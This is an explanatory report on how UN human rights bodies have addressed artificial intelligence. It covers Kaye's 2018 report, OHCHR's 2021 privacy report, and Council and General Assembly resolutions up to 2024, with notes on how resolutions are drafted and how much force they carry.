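# The Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution on artificial intelligence and the UN's earlier work on AI

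## Which UN bodies deal with AI and human rights, and what a resolution can do

On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted without a vote Resolution 63/15, on the implications of artificial intelligence (AI) for human rights. It is the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, as Professor Yuval Shany noted in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

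In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, a legal advocacy group, Velez (2026) counted 37 resolutions from the Council's session of 7 September to 7 October. Nine concerned violations in particular countries. The others, including resolution 63/15, are thematic, meaning that they address a subject rather than a country. How much a thematic resolution can achieve depends on whom it addresses, how firmly it is worded, and whether there is money to carry it out.

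### The Council, the Assembly and the UN human rights office

All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly (the Assembly) in New York. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council (the Council) in March 2006, by 170 votes to 4 with 3 abstentions, to replace the Commission on Human Rights. The founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), usually cited as resolution 60/251, made the Council a "subsidiary organ" of the Assembly. The Assembly elects the Council's 47 member states by secret ballot, receives its annual report, and can vote by a two-thirds majority to suspend a member for gross and systematic human rights violations. Africa and Asia hold 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, Western Europe and others 7, and Eastern Europe 6. Members serve three-year terms and must step down after two terms in a row.

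In July 2026 the General Assembly considered making the Human Rights Council a principal UN organ, on a level with the Security Council and the Assembly itself, but left its status unchanged, according to *Peacocks & Procedure* (Last and Lee, 2026). The book is a guide for new delegates by a British diplomat who has attended every regular session and a former adviser to the Australian mission.

Under resolution 60/251, the Council may hold debates, review each state's human rights record, respond to emergencies and make recommendations, including to the Assembly on how international human rights law should develop. It cannot pass laws or penalize governments. It has more practical powers within the UN's own human rights system, where it can appoint experts, set up inquiries and give work to UN staff.

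Most of that work falls to the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the part of the UN's permanent secretariat that deals with human rights. Volker Türk heads the office, which has no vote in the Council. Its staff run the Council's meetings, organise its panels and write the reports that states ask for. Last and Lee describe the office as "chronically underfunded".

The Council can create work for OHCHR, but the General Assembly controls the UN's regular budget. If a draft resolution would cost money, the secretariat issues a statement of its "programme budget implications", which estimates the cost. The Assembly's own drafts go through a similar check. When it voted to create the Council in 2006, it had a report on the cost from its budget committee, the Fifth Committee.

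An estimate does not guarantee that the money will be available. In June 2025 the High Commissioner wrote to the Council's President that OHCHR could not carry out certain activities the Council had ordered, in either 2025 or 2026, because of the UN's financial crisis. The Council responded with a decision expressing concern, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). It had already postponed many of OHCHR's tasks at an earlier session for the same reason.

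### The Council's independent experts

The Council can also draw advice on AI from its special procedures, the independent experts and working groups it appoints to report on a theme or a country. They are best known by the title "Special Rapporteur". The UN Human Rights Council's *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007), or resolution 5/1, contains the rules for choosing them. Governments, non-governmental organisations and others may nominate candidates, a consultative group draws up a list, the Council's President proposes a name and the Council approves it. Nobody with a decision-making post in a government may serve, and no one may stay in the same role for more than six years.

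These experts act in a personal capacity. If a Special Rapporteur finds that some use of AI violates the right to privacy, that is a specialist's considered view, and states have not agreed to it. The experts still depend on states, because a thematic mandate ends after three years unless it is renewed. They also depend on the same strained budget as OHCHR. Savings have cut reporting and resources for about one in four thematic mandates, according to the civil society statement in *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights at the end of the October session.

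The Advisory Committee is the Council's think tank, with 18 experts whom the Council elects by secret ballot. It has less freedom than the special procedures. It produces studies only when the Council requests them, and it can propose research topics but may not adopt resolutions or decisions. Last and Lee, both insiders, think too few of its members are up to the job, but each study has to be assessed on its own merits.

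### How to read a resolution

The United Nations Editorial Manual defines resolutions as "formal expressions of the opinion or will of United Nations organs". Nearly all have two parts. The preamble gives reasons and context in unnumbered paragraphs that open with words such as "Recalling" or "Noting with satisfaction". In the numbered operative paragraphs that follow, each opening with a present-tense verb, the Council states its position or asks for something. A sentence about surveillance, for example, carries less weight in the preamble than in a numbered paragraph, so negotiators argue about placement as well as wording.

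They argue most about the opening verb. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* lists 34 commonly used verbs alphabetically, from "accepts" to "urges", without ranking them by force. The ranking comes from diplomatic habit and the Council's powers. Five verbs cover most of what a reader needs. The example for "notes" follows the usage that Last and Lee describe. The other examples come from the Council's session of February and March 2026, as summarised in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions*.

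| Verb | What the Council does with it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Records that something exists, without approving it | A state that dislikes a report asks for "notes" in place of "welcomes"; "notes with appreciation" is the usual compromise |
| Encourages | Makes a mild appeal | The Special Rapporteur on the right to food should keep considering trade policy |
| Calls upon | Makes a firmer appeal, most often to states | States should eliminate laws that criminalise homelessness |
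| Requests | Gives a task to a UN official or body | The High Commissioner is to hold a workshop in 2028 and report on it |
| Decides | Uses a power of the Council's own | The mandate on freedom of expression continues for three years |

The force of a resolution's wording depends as much on the addressee as on the verb. A government that the Council "calls upon" to act is free to do nothing. In the same session, the Council used those words to tell OHCHR to continue supporting a tool that monitors the effects of sanctions, and in that case they were much like an instruction.

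Suppose that a resolution on AI contained these two paragraphs, both invented for illustration:

> 7. *Encourages* States to assess the effects of artificial intelligence systems on human rights before public authorities begin to use them;
>
> 8. *Requests* OHCHR to study how public authorities use artificial intelligence in decisions about welfare benefits, and to report its findings to the Council at the sixty-sixth session.

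Paragraph 7 has no deadline, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. A government that buys a system without any assessment has only ignored advice. Paragraph 8 assigns a report to OHCHR and sets a date for it. OHCHR has to assign staff, the secretariat has to estimate the cost, and the report will be discussed in autumn 2027 unless the money runs out. Paragraph 8 is far more likely to be carried out, but it only produces a document, whereas paragraph 7 would change how governments treat people if they took it seriously.

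### From draft to adoption

A resolution starts with one state or a core group of states, which drafts the text, leads its negotiation and presents it. Within a core group, one state, the "penholder", does the actual drafting. Core group members need not belong to the Council. Velez reported that Bangladesh and other states of the Global South led the work on Resolution 63/15.

The core group circulates a first version, the "zero draft", and negotiates it in meetings open to all states. The Council's rules call for at least one such meeting, and a contested text may need four or more. Non-governmental organisations can usually attend and comment. The core group then submits the draft, normally in the second-to-last week of the session. Other states can show support by co-sponsoring the draft before submission or up to two weeks after the session ends, so the number of co-sponsors may still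 grow after the resolution is adopted.

Only the 47 members take part in the final stage. Any of them can propose an amendment or ask for a vote, and a draft passes if more members vote for it than against it. If no member asks for a vote, the President declares the text adopted. The Council usually adopts texts this way. It did so for 25 of the 28 texts it adopted at its June and July 2026 session, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). States still put forward 20 written amendments at that session. The Council voted down nine, and the sponsors withdrew the other eleven. The Council rarely defeats a resolution, and first did so in 2021, according to the magazine UN Today.

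Adoption without a vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. A member that objects to all or part of a text can let it pass and then disassociate itself, stating for the record that it does not join the consensus. According to Last and Lee, delegations do this when they dislike a passage, but not strongly enough to vote against it or block it. The 146 UN member states outside the Council can neither call for a vote nor cast one, so their silence during adoption is little evidence of what they think.

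### Why resolutions do not bind states, and how they can still matter

A treaty binds a state that has consented to it, normally by ratifying it. The two central human rights treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers rights such as privacy, fair trial and freedom of expression, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers work, health, education and social security. The General Assembly adopted both in 1966. States that have ratified them have the same obligations whether or not AI is involved.

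States do not ratify Council resolutions, which Last and Lee call "non-binding political expressions" of states' positions. States are responsible for implementing them at home, according to ISHR Academy, the training site of the International Service for Human Rights, but the Council has few ways to make them do so. The Council regularly reviews every UN member's human rights record, but its thematic resolutions are not among the listed bases for that review. Resolution 5/1 bases the review on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties that the state has joined and the state's own voluntary pledges. The review also takes account of the law of armed conflict.

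Resolutions can still have effects in roughly three ways. The first is by influencing how existing treaties are interpreted. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, and it was written decades before anyone used AI to profile people. When the Council affirms that this protection covers such profiling, states acquire no new duty, but a government will find it harder to argue that the existing one doesn't apply. Its lawyers can still answer that 47 states in Geneva cannot amend a treaty, and they will have a better case if their government disassociated itself from the resolution when it was adopted. The interpretation deserves more weight when the resolution has broader support.

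Resolutions also supply wording for later resolutions. At the first negotiating meeting on an updated text, the core group explains where its new language comes from, usually earlier Council and Assembly resolutions. Delegates who accepted a phrase two years ago have a weak basis for rejecting it now. Small changes in a repeated sentence are therefore often the best sign of what states fought over, and deletions can be as informative as additions.

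A resolution's most tangible effect is to create mandates. A Special Rapporteur's post, an OHCHR report or an Advisory Committee study begins with a paragraph in a resolution, and drafters often draw on the resulting work for the next resolution.

### The UN Guiding Principles and human rights due diligence

Treaties bind states, but companies build and sell most AI systems. To address this gap, UN bodies use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the UN Guiding Principles), which the Council endorsed in 2011. The principles, which are not a treaty, have three parts: states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and people harmed by companies should have access to a remedy. The first part builds on duties that states already have under human rights law. The second is an expectation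 that is enforceable only where a national law or a contract makes it so.

Companies are supposed to meet that expectation through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their harmful effects on human rights. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first look for possible harm, perhaps by testing whether the software marks women down and by talking to people it has ranked. It would act on what it found by changing the product or refusing certain sales, then check whether the change worked and report publicly on the results. The process has to continue after launch because a new version of the model, or a customer who uses it for dismissals instead of hiring, can create a risk that the first check could not have caught. Unlike ordinary commercial due diligence, in which a buyer looks for risks to its own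 money, human rights due diligence covers risks to other people, including those who never chose to deal with the firm.

States can apply the same process to AI systems they buy or run, and they can require companies by law to follow it. OHCHR made this process the central concept of its June 2026 report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

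## 2018 to 2022: AI as one part of privacy, free expression and new technologies

Until 2023, states and UN experts discussed AI mostly in documents on privacy, freedom of expression, or "new and emerging digital technologies" in general. The UN's human rights bodies already dealt with the first two subjects. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on privacy in the digital age in 2013 and the Human Rights Council followed in 2015, according to the list of earlier texts in the Assembly's 2024 resolution *The right to privacy in the digital age*. The Council had also inherited an expert on freedom of expression from its predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights.

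### David Kaye's report on freedom of expression

In 2018, David Kaye, then Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, sent the General Assembly a report on AI. *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018) described AI as a "constellation" of processes and technologies that let computers complement or replace tasks that people otherwise perform, such as making decisions. OHCHR used this description in 2021, noting that AI had no generally accepted definition.

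Kaye examined three online uses of AI. Search engines and social media companies use it to choose what each person sees. Their software ranks content higher if it holds attention, so posts with little engagement are rarely seen, and people who understand the ranking can exploit it with bots or popular hashtags.

Companies also used AI to find and remove content, and governments were pressing them to do it faster. Kaye worried that because companies lose little by wrongly deleting a post, their systems would tend to delete too much. He cited DeepText, an Instagram filter that treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data linked the word with "illegal".

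His last example was profiling for advertising. Advertisers had been able to hide job and housing advertisements from older workers, women or ethnic minorities, and political campaigns could show different messages to different voters.

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression if it acts under a clear law, for one of a few listed aims, and by the least intrusive means, but it may never interfere with the right to hold an opinion. Kaye asked whether AI could interfere with this right by shaping how people form opinions, given that a handful of companies handle most searches and users may assume the ranking of results is objective. He left the question open because courts and treaty bodies had hardly dealt with it.

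On privacy, he pointed out that companies infer facts people never gave them, such as their religion, health or sexual orientation. On discrimination, he cited error rates of up to 20 per cent when facial recognition software was used on women and people with darker skin.

He thought AI also often interfered with the right to a remedy. People rarely know that an algorithm made a decision about them. If they find out, even an expert may be unable to explain the decision, and some companies had begun to let software handle complaints.

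Kaye wanted public bodies to consult the public and assess the effects on human rights before buying or using an AI system, and then to let outside experts audit it regularly. He also wanted states to make companies carry out assessments and audits. He was wary of a single comprehensive AI law, which no state had yet proposed, because he expected it to lack detail and so be too strict or too lax. He preferred rules for particular sectors and better use of data protection law.

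Kaye thought companies should tell users where they use AI, publish how often users contest removals and how often they win, and have people review complaints. He also thought they should make all their AI code auditable. Companies objected that audits would expose trade secrets. Kaye answered that they could deposit their algorithms with experts bound to confidentiality, or show them privately to a regulator, as makers of gambling machines already did in Australia and New Zealand.

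He argued that the ethics codes companies and governments were writing at the time could help engineers apply human rights but could not replace those rights, because human rights law binds every state. He noted that a British parliamentary committee's 200-page report on AI did not mention human rights once.

Parts of the report are out of date. Kaye wrote that algorithms could not detect irony or judge cultural context, which today's language models often can, and he expected only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, for the foreseeable future. His point about remedies doesn't depend on either claim, because people who don't know that software made a decision cannot challenge it, however good the software is.

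### Resolutions 41/11 and 47/23

Kaye spoke only for himself, but states started their own, much more general discussion in March 2019, when Austria, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea made a joint statement in the Council with 56 other states. They called new technologies a great opportunity that could create new problems for human rights if badly managed, according to the text published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Brazil and Morocco then joined the four to form the core group for Resolution 41/11, which the Council adopted without a vote on 11 July 2019.

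The numbered paragraphs of the UN Human Rights Council's 2019 resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, only arrange further work, and the resolution makes no demands on governments or companies. The Council asked its Advisory Committee for a report, due in mid-2021, on the "possible impacts, opportunities and challenges" of new technologies, and scheduled a panel discussion for 2020. The committee had to write the report without extra money. The Universal Rights Group put the additional cost of the whole resolution at $50,600.

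The result was a 19-page report by the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (2021). Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group that followed the series, says in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) that the report mapped the effects of new technologies, outlined good practice in countries and regions, and called for a systematic review of the UN's own work.

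Two months later the same core group brought a second resolution, 47/23, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021). Unlike the 2019 preamble, which named no right under threat, this one lists equality, expression, peaceful assembly, association, privacy and an effective remedy. It also stresses safeguards and "human oversight". The numbered paragraphs are still mostly about process. The Council asked OHCHR to hold two expert consultations and report on them. The first, with a report in 2022, was on how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles. The second, with a report in 2023, was on technical standards, the specifications engineers agree on so that products work together. The Council also invited OHCHR to keep helping companies with human rights due diligence and to advise governments that asked for help with laws.

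This time the Council held a vote, on 13 July 2021. Forty-four members voted in favour and none against, while China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained. The same three and Cameroon abstained that afternoon on a resolution about human rights on the Internet, according to UN Geneva's *AFTERNOON* (2021). The three may therefore have objected more to the Council's language on online freedoms than to anything specific to new technology.

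Neither resolution mentions artificial intelligence, although the Council had already done so in a privacy resolution in September 2019. The broad wording looks deliberate. South Korea's ambassador, Taeho Lee (2021), in *HRC48*, speaking for the core group, praised a "holistic" approach that covered the broad spectrum of effects on human rights. General wording probably made agreement easier, and it will not go out of date when the technology changes. But a lawyer challenging a police force's crime-prediction software would find very little in 47/23 to cite. The core group did not turn the series towards AI until 2023, and it renewed the series again in 2025.

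### OHCHR's 2021 report on AI and privacy

The privacy resolutions produced the most detailed UN work on AI in these years. In December 2018 the Assembly invited discussion of how profiling, automated decision-making and machine learning, "sometimes referred to as artificial intelligence", affect privacy. Profiling means combining data about people to infer their traits or predict their behaviour. In automated decision-making, software makes decisions with little or no human involvement. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

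Nine months later, the UN Human Rights Council repeated the Assembly's words in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2019), or Resolution 42/15, and asked OHCHR to hold an expert seminar and write a report on the subject. OHCHR held the seminar online in May 2020 and postponed the report by a year. The report, also titled *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), came out on 13 September 2021, when Michelle Bachelet was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

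OHCHR described how AI can cause harm at each stage from data collection to decision. AI systems need large data sets, which gives companies and states a reason to collect as much data as they can and keep it for a long time. Someone who merges several data sets can often identify people in supposedly anonymous records. Software then infers things such as a person's mental health or political leanings, and officials or employers act on these inferences although they are only probabilities. A small error rate affects more people as a system grows. To take an invented example, a fraud detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of two million honest benefit claimants flags 20,000 people. When nobody can explain how the system reached its result, those people have trouble proving it wrong.

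The report covers four sectors. The first is policing, national security, criminal justice and borders, where authorities use software to predict where crime will happen or who will reoffend. If police have watched a minority neighbourhood more closely than others, their records will contain more arrests there, and a program trained on those records may direct police back to it. OHCHR said that a prediction from such software should not count as reasonable suspicion on its own. It was also concerned about remote facial recognition, which lets a state follow people through public places and can deter them from protesting. Another concern was software that is supposed to read emotions from faces, because researchers have found only a weak link between facial expressions and emotions.

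The main example in public services was a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court had stopped because it infringed the right to privacy. The system let authorities combine previously separate records on work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and they had aimed it at poor and minority neighbourhoods.

Employers were using AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people. During the pandemic, that monitoring had extended into employees' homes. OHCHR doubted that consent offered much protection, since workers might have to give up privacy to get or keep a job.

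OHCHR repeated many of Kaye's points about online platforms, and added that recommendation systems had suggested attackers as possible friends to survivors of violence. It left health, education, housing and finance for later study.

OHCHR based its recommendations on the ordinary legal test for interference with privacy. A state has to act under a law and for a legitimate purpose. It must also show that the measure is necessary and proportionate, which includes checking whether something less intrusive would work as well. Some uses of AI can pass this test with the right safeguards. OHCHR concluded that others cannot, and asked states for three kinds of prohibition:

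- **A ban on AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.** OHCHR gave two examples: social scoring of individuals by governments, and systems that sort people into groups on grounds such as race or religion, where the law prohibits discrimination.
- **A moratorium, or temporary suspension, on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights.** It would last until adequate safeguards are in place.
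- **A moratorium on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces.** Biometric recognition identifies people by features such as the face, voice or gait. The suspension would last at least until the authorities could show that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology has no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. They would also have to carry out recommendations from an earlier OHCHR report.

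OHCHR did not ask for a general halt to AI, although some accounts suggested it did. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, wrote at one point that the High Commissioner wanted a moratorium on "the sale and use of AI", but described the recommendation correctly later in the same text. OHCHR also did not name emotion recognition among the uses to ban, despite its doubts about the science, and its example of social scoring concerned only governments.

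The recommendation's weak point is the term "high risk". OHCHR named remote real-time facial recognition as an example and listed sectors that regulators should address first, including policing, employment and health care, but it gave no test for deciding which other systems qualify. A government could accept the whole recommendation and still conclude that none of its own systems were high-risk.

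For AI systems that remain in use, OHCHR recommended human rights due diligence throughout their life cycle, independent oversight, and public registers of the AI tools used where human rights are most at stake. Like Kaye, it preferred sector-specific rules, but it was more open to new legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks. It cited the European Commission's proposed AI Act as an example of this approach.

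### What the Council took from the report

The Council adopted its next privacy resolution, 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age*, without a vote on 7 October 2021, less than four weeks after the report came out. Brazil and Germany led the negotiations, according to APC. Council members accepted much of OHCHR's advice on managing AI systems, but none of the prohibitions it recommended.

| Subject | What OHCHR recommended | What the Council adopted in 48/4 |
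| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses that cannot comply with human rights law | An express ban | No ban |
| High-risk AI systems | A moratorium on sale and use | No moratorium, but states should regulate the sale, transfer, use and export of surveillance technologies |
| Remote biometric recognition in public | A moratorium on use | States should ensure that biometric recognition does not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, including of peaceful protesters |
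| Due diligence | States and companies should conduct it throughout the AI life cycle | The Council "encourages" states and, "where applicable", companies to do so |
| Discrimination | States and companies should assess and monitor AI systems for it | The Council "calls upon" states and "encourages" companies to do more against it |
| Explaining decisions | States should require it where AI significantly affects rights | No such clause |
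| Outside audits | States and companies should make them possible | No such clause |

The paragraph on due diligence follows OHCHR's wording closely, repeating its six verbs for what states and companies do with systems ("design, develop, deploy, sell, obtain or operate"). So states, or at least their drafters, had read the report, and they left out the bans knowingly. They also referred to it coolly, "noting with interest" OHCHR's privacy reports.

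Resolution 48/4 also left out two provisions of the Council's 2019 resolution, 42/15, though these omissions are less obvious. The 2019 resolution listed "human-centred auditing mechanisms" among the ways to reduce the risks of AI. In the matching paragraph of 48/4, the Council replaced them with due diligence and human oversight. Due diligence is a broader process, but a company can do it on itself, while an audit can bring in an outsider. The 2019 resolution also called upon states to set up or maintain independent bodies to oversee government surveillance. The numbered paragraphs of 48/4 do not include that request. It has not lapsed, because the preamble of 48/4 recalls all the Council's earlier privacy resolutions, but negotiators can no longer quote it from the most recent text.

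In 2021 the Council expressed concern, for the first time in its privacy series, about reports that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people who are not white. It also recognised that "racially and otherwise discriminatory outcomes" must be prevented at every stage from design to use. That phrase came from a 2020 Assembly resolution, which *To protect privacy in the digital age*, by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, linked to the worldwide protests after the murder of George Floyd.

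The bans were most likely left out to avoid a vote. Police forces in many countries were already using facial recognition, and a single member could have forced a vote on a moratorium. Non-governmental organisations were not satisfied. APC wanted the Council to support a global moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law. Two years later, Global Partners Digital still regretted that the Council had not adopted such a ban.

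### UNESCO's Recommendation, military technology and neurotechnology

States accepted a firmer line on some uses of AI at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In November 2021 its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in which they agreed that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. OHCHR had cited a draft of that passage to support its own call for a ban on social scoring. The Recommendation also covers much that the Council had barely touched, such as the environment, culture and research, and recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems. Although it is a text on ethics, respect for human rights comes first among its values, which partly answers Kaye's complaint about ethics codes. It does not bind states, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. The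 UN General Assembly later took note of it "with appreciation" in *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*.

The Council turned to two specialised subjects in October 2022. Resolution 51/22 concerns new and emerging technologies in the military domain, including weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the human rights implications and report in 2025, but did not take up the UN Secretary-General's earlier call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. States were already discussing these weapons in separate arms control talks in Geneva, where the main legal reference is the law of armed conflict. A study for the Council could also consider human rights law, which applies during war and to how armies and police use the same technology in peacetime.

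In Resolution 51/3 the Council asked the Advisory Committee for a similar study of neurotechnology, due in 2024. Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter nervous system activity, such as an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor. Many use machine learning to interpret brain signals. Kaye and OHCHR had worried about inferences from searches, purchases and faces, whereas these devices allow inferences directly from brain activity. If an employer required staff to wear a headset that tracked their attention, the dispute would involve freedom of thought as well as privacy. A state may restrict privacy for good reason, but it may not restrict freedom of thought at all.

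## 2023 and 2024: the Council's first AI-centred text and the General Assembly's AI resolutions

On 14 July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted Resolution 53/29 without a vote. It was the first resolution in the new-technologies series to focus on AI, and its core group was the same as in 2019 and 2021. The Council had mentioned AI in its privacy resolutions since 2019 but had not yet dealt with AI's effects on human rights in general. AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023) nevertheless described Resolution 53/29 as the Council's "first look at the development of AI".

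### AI in Resolution 53/29

The UN Human Rights Council put most of its points about AI into one long numbered paragraph. It "highlights" the need to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the AI life cycle, meaning every stage from design through use to withdrawal. It then names six matters that need particular attention:

- protecting people from harm, through safe systems, human rights impact assessments, due diligence, human oversight, legal responsibility and effective remedies;
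- protecting people from discrimination, including by making sure that training data are accurate and representative, and by auditing the data for bias;
- transparency, and "adequate explainability" of decisions that AI supports, taking into account how high the risk to human rights is;
- handling data, from collection to deletion, in line with states' legal obligations and with companies' responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles;
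- strengthening, where necessary, governments' capacity to oversee AI and enforce rules on it;
- research and good practice on preventing AI from spreading disinformation and hate speech, without infringing freedom of expression.

Explainability and audits are the most interesting items, because OHCHR had recommended both in 2021 and the Council had left both out of that year's privacy resolution. A decision is explainable if someone can give the reasons for it in terms that the person affected can use. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, for example, she needs to know whether her income or her postcode counted against her. The word "adequate" leaves room for judgement, and a film recommendation needs less explanation than a refusal of asylum. The wording on audits is narrower than OHCHR's advice. It covers training data, not the finished system, and the Council did not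 say who should do the audits.

The paragraph also uses a weak verb and names no addressee. When the Council "highlights" something, it draws attention to it without asking anyone to act, so a government that never explains its automated decisions has not refused a request from the Council.

In the preamble, the Council recognised that AI can help people enjoy their rights, for example through better health care and education, "when adequate human rights safeguards are in place". It saw "serious risks" when AI is used without safeguards in areas such as tracking, facial recognition, realistic synthetic images, predicting behaviour and scoring individuals. It also stressed that certain applications of AI "present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but did not name any.

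Global Partners Digital called that last phrase a weakened version of the recommendation it and ARTICLE 19 had wanted, to halt or ban AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law. It also read behavioural prediction and scoring as the Council's examples of unacceptable applications. That reading is generous, because the Council listed them only among uses that can be risky without appropriate safeguards. A government that scores its citizens could reply that its own safeguards are good enough. Global Partners Digital also regretted that the Council had not asked more explicitly for safeguards before anyone uses a system, and noted that the list of groups at particular risk leaves out migrants and refugees, on whom border authorities often use AI.

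The Council made firmer requests of OHCHR. It asked for a 2024 report mapping the UN human rights bodies' work on new technologies, including AI, and the gaps in that work. A second report, due in 2025, was to cover how technology companies apply the UN Guiding Principles. The Council also asked the High Commissioner to expand his office's capacity in this field and to advise states that wanted help.

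### China and India disassociate

China and India disassociated themselves from the consensus but did not ask for a vote, AFP reported. China's representative objected to "controversial content", a phrase that does not identify which paragraphs were in dispute. China rejected the entire resolution, according to The Wire's *From China to AI, how India voted*. China had already abstained on the 2021 text, so its reservations about the series predated the material on AI.

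India was milder. Its mission in Geneva thanked the core group for its constructive approach and recognised the potential of digital technologies for human rights in *General Comments by India* (2023). The Wire reported that India wanted "incremental" steps on AI. India had voted for the 2021 resolution, which did not mention AI, so it probably found the new AI paragraphs premature.

Either country could have forced a vote but would almost certainly have lost it. Their disassociation still weakens the resolution, because together they have more than a third of the world's population and China is a leading AI developer.

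### The privacy resolution of October 2023

The UN Human Rights Council returned to AI three months later in its next privacy resolution, 54/21, which it adopted without a vote on 12 October 2023. Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico were the main sponsors, according to the Council's *Summary record of the 48th meeting* (2023). The resolution's theme was data protection, and the Council addressed much of the text on AI directly to states or companies.

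It called upon states to consider laws that would make companies build privacy and other rights into AI from the design stage, and to do more against discrimination by AI systems. It encouraged companies to explain algorithmic decisions adequately and to ensure that training data are representative and "legally collected". Legal collection matters a great deal for chatbots because companies train them on huge amounts of web text, much of it about identifiable people.

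The Council kept its 2021 paragraph on due diligence, with its mild verb "encourages", and extended it slightly. States and companies should now "systematically" assess their systems, including those that they "conceptualize" but have not begun to design.

The most important change concerned systems that no safeguard can fix. The Council acknowledged that some applications of new technologies, including AI, "may not be compatible with international human rights law". ARTICLE 19 welcomed this in its review of the session. Being in a numbered paragraph gives the statement more weight than July's mention of "unacceptable risk", which is in a preamble, but "may not" is cautious wording.

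The Council also stressed that facial recognition and other remote biometric surveillance raise "serious concerns" about proportionality. It still did not ask for the moratorium OHCHR had recommended. But proportionality is part of OHCHR's legal test, so a lawyer could quote the sentence in a case against a police force.

The United States undercut that argument before the text was adopted. It joined the consensus, but its ambassador, Michele Taylor, said that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. In the American view, that standard does not require states to consider necessity or proportionality. On this reading, the resolution expressed concern about facial recognition but did not change the law. The Council recorded her statement, which shows that a state can dispute the legal meaning of a resolution without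 disassociating itself from it.

### The Assembly's resolution on human rights and digital technologies

The Assembly took up the same subjects that autumn. Czechia drafted a resolution on human rights and digital technologies and submitted it with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands. In *The UN General Assembly adopts the first resolution on human rights* (2023), the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as the Assembly's first comprehensive initiative in this field. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 19 December 2023 as Resolution 78/213.

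Most of the resolution is about Internet shutdowns, encryption, surveillance, disinformation and unequal access to technology. Three paragraphs near the end cover AI, and these resemble Resolution 53/29 but use stronger verbs. The Council had highlighted the importance of due diligence and explainability, while the UN General Assembly "calls upon" member states "and, where applicable, other stakeholders" to promote explainability and conduct due diligence, including regular human rights impact assessments throughout the life cycle. In the preamble, the Assembly also dropped the Council's "may" and recognised that certain applications of new technologies "are not compatible" with human rights law.

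It then asked states and others to prevent harm from AI, and to "refrain from or cease" using AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights, "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place. The Council had twice declined to request this.

States' objections were about speech. When the Assembly's human rights committee, the Third Committee, approved the draft, Denmark and the United Kingdom thought its protection of free expression was weak, according to the United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 12 Draft Resolutions*. Singapore was disappointed for nearly the opposite reason, because the drafters had left out wording on states' legitimate role in countering online harm. Denmark and Singapore evidently disagree on this even though they belong to the same core group in Geneva. When the text came up for renewal in November 2025, India's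 reservation was about the condemnation of Internet shutdowns, according to the Permanent Mission of India, New York's *Explanation of Position* (2025). With attention on these disputes, a strong sentence on AI may have passed more easily than it would have in a resolution about AI alone.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which is mainly about development. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had told the government to lead efforts towards an international framework, and the resolution's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also came from that order. The draft had 55 sponsors on 11 March 2024. When the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, as Resolution 78/265, more than 120 other states backed it, UN News (2024) reported. The American ambassador told the Assembly that countries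 must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers only "the non-military domain". It lists 11 life-cycle stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and the Assembly reused this list in its next two AI resolutions. Its definition of trustworthy AI includes full respect for human rights and protection of privacy. The Assembly's many appeals to spread trustworthy AI therefore do not apply to systems that violate human rights, but no one has the job of deciding which systems meet the definition.

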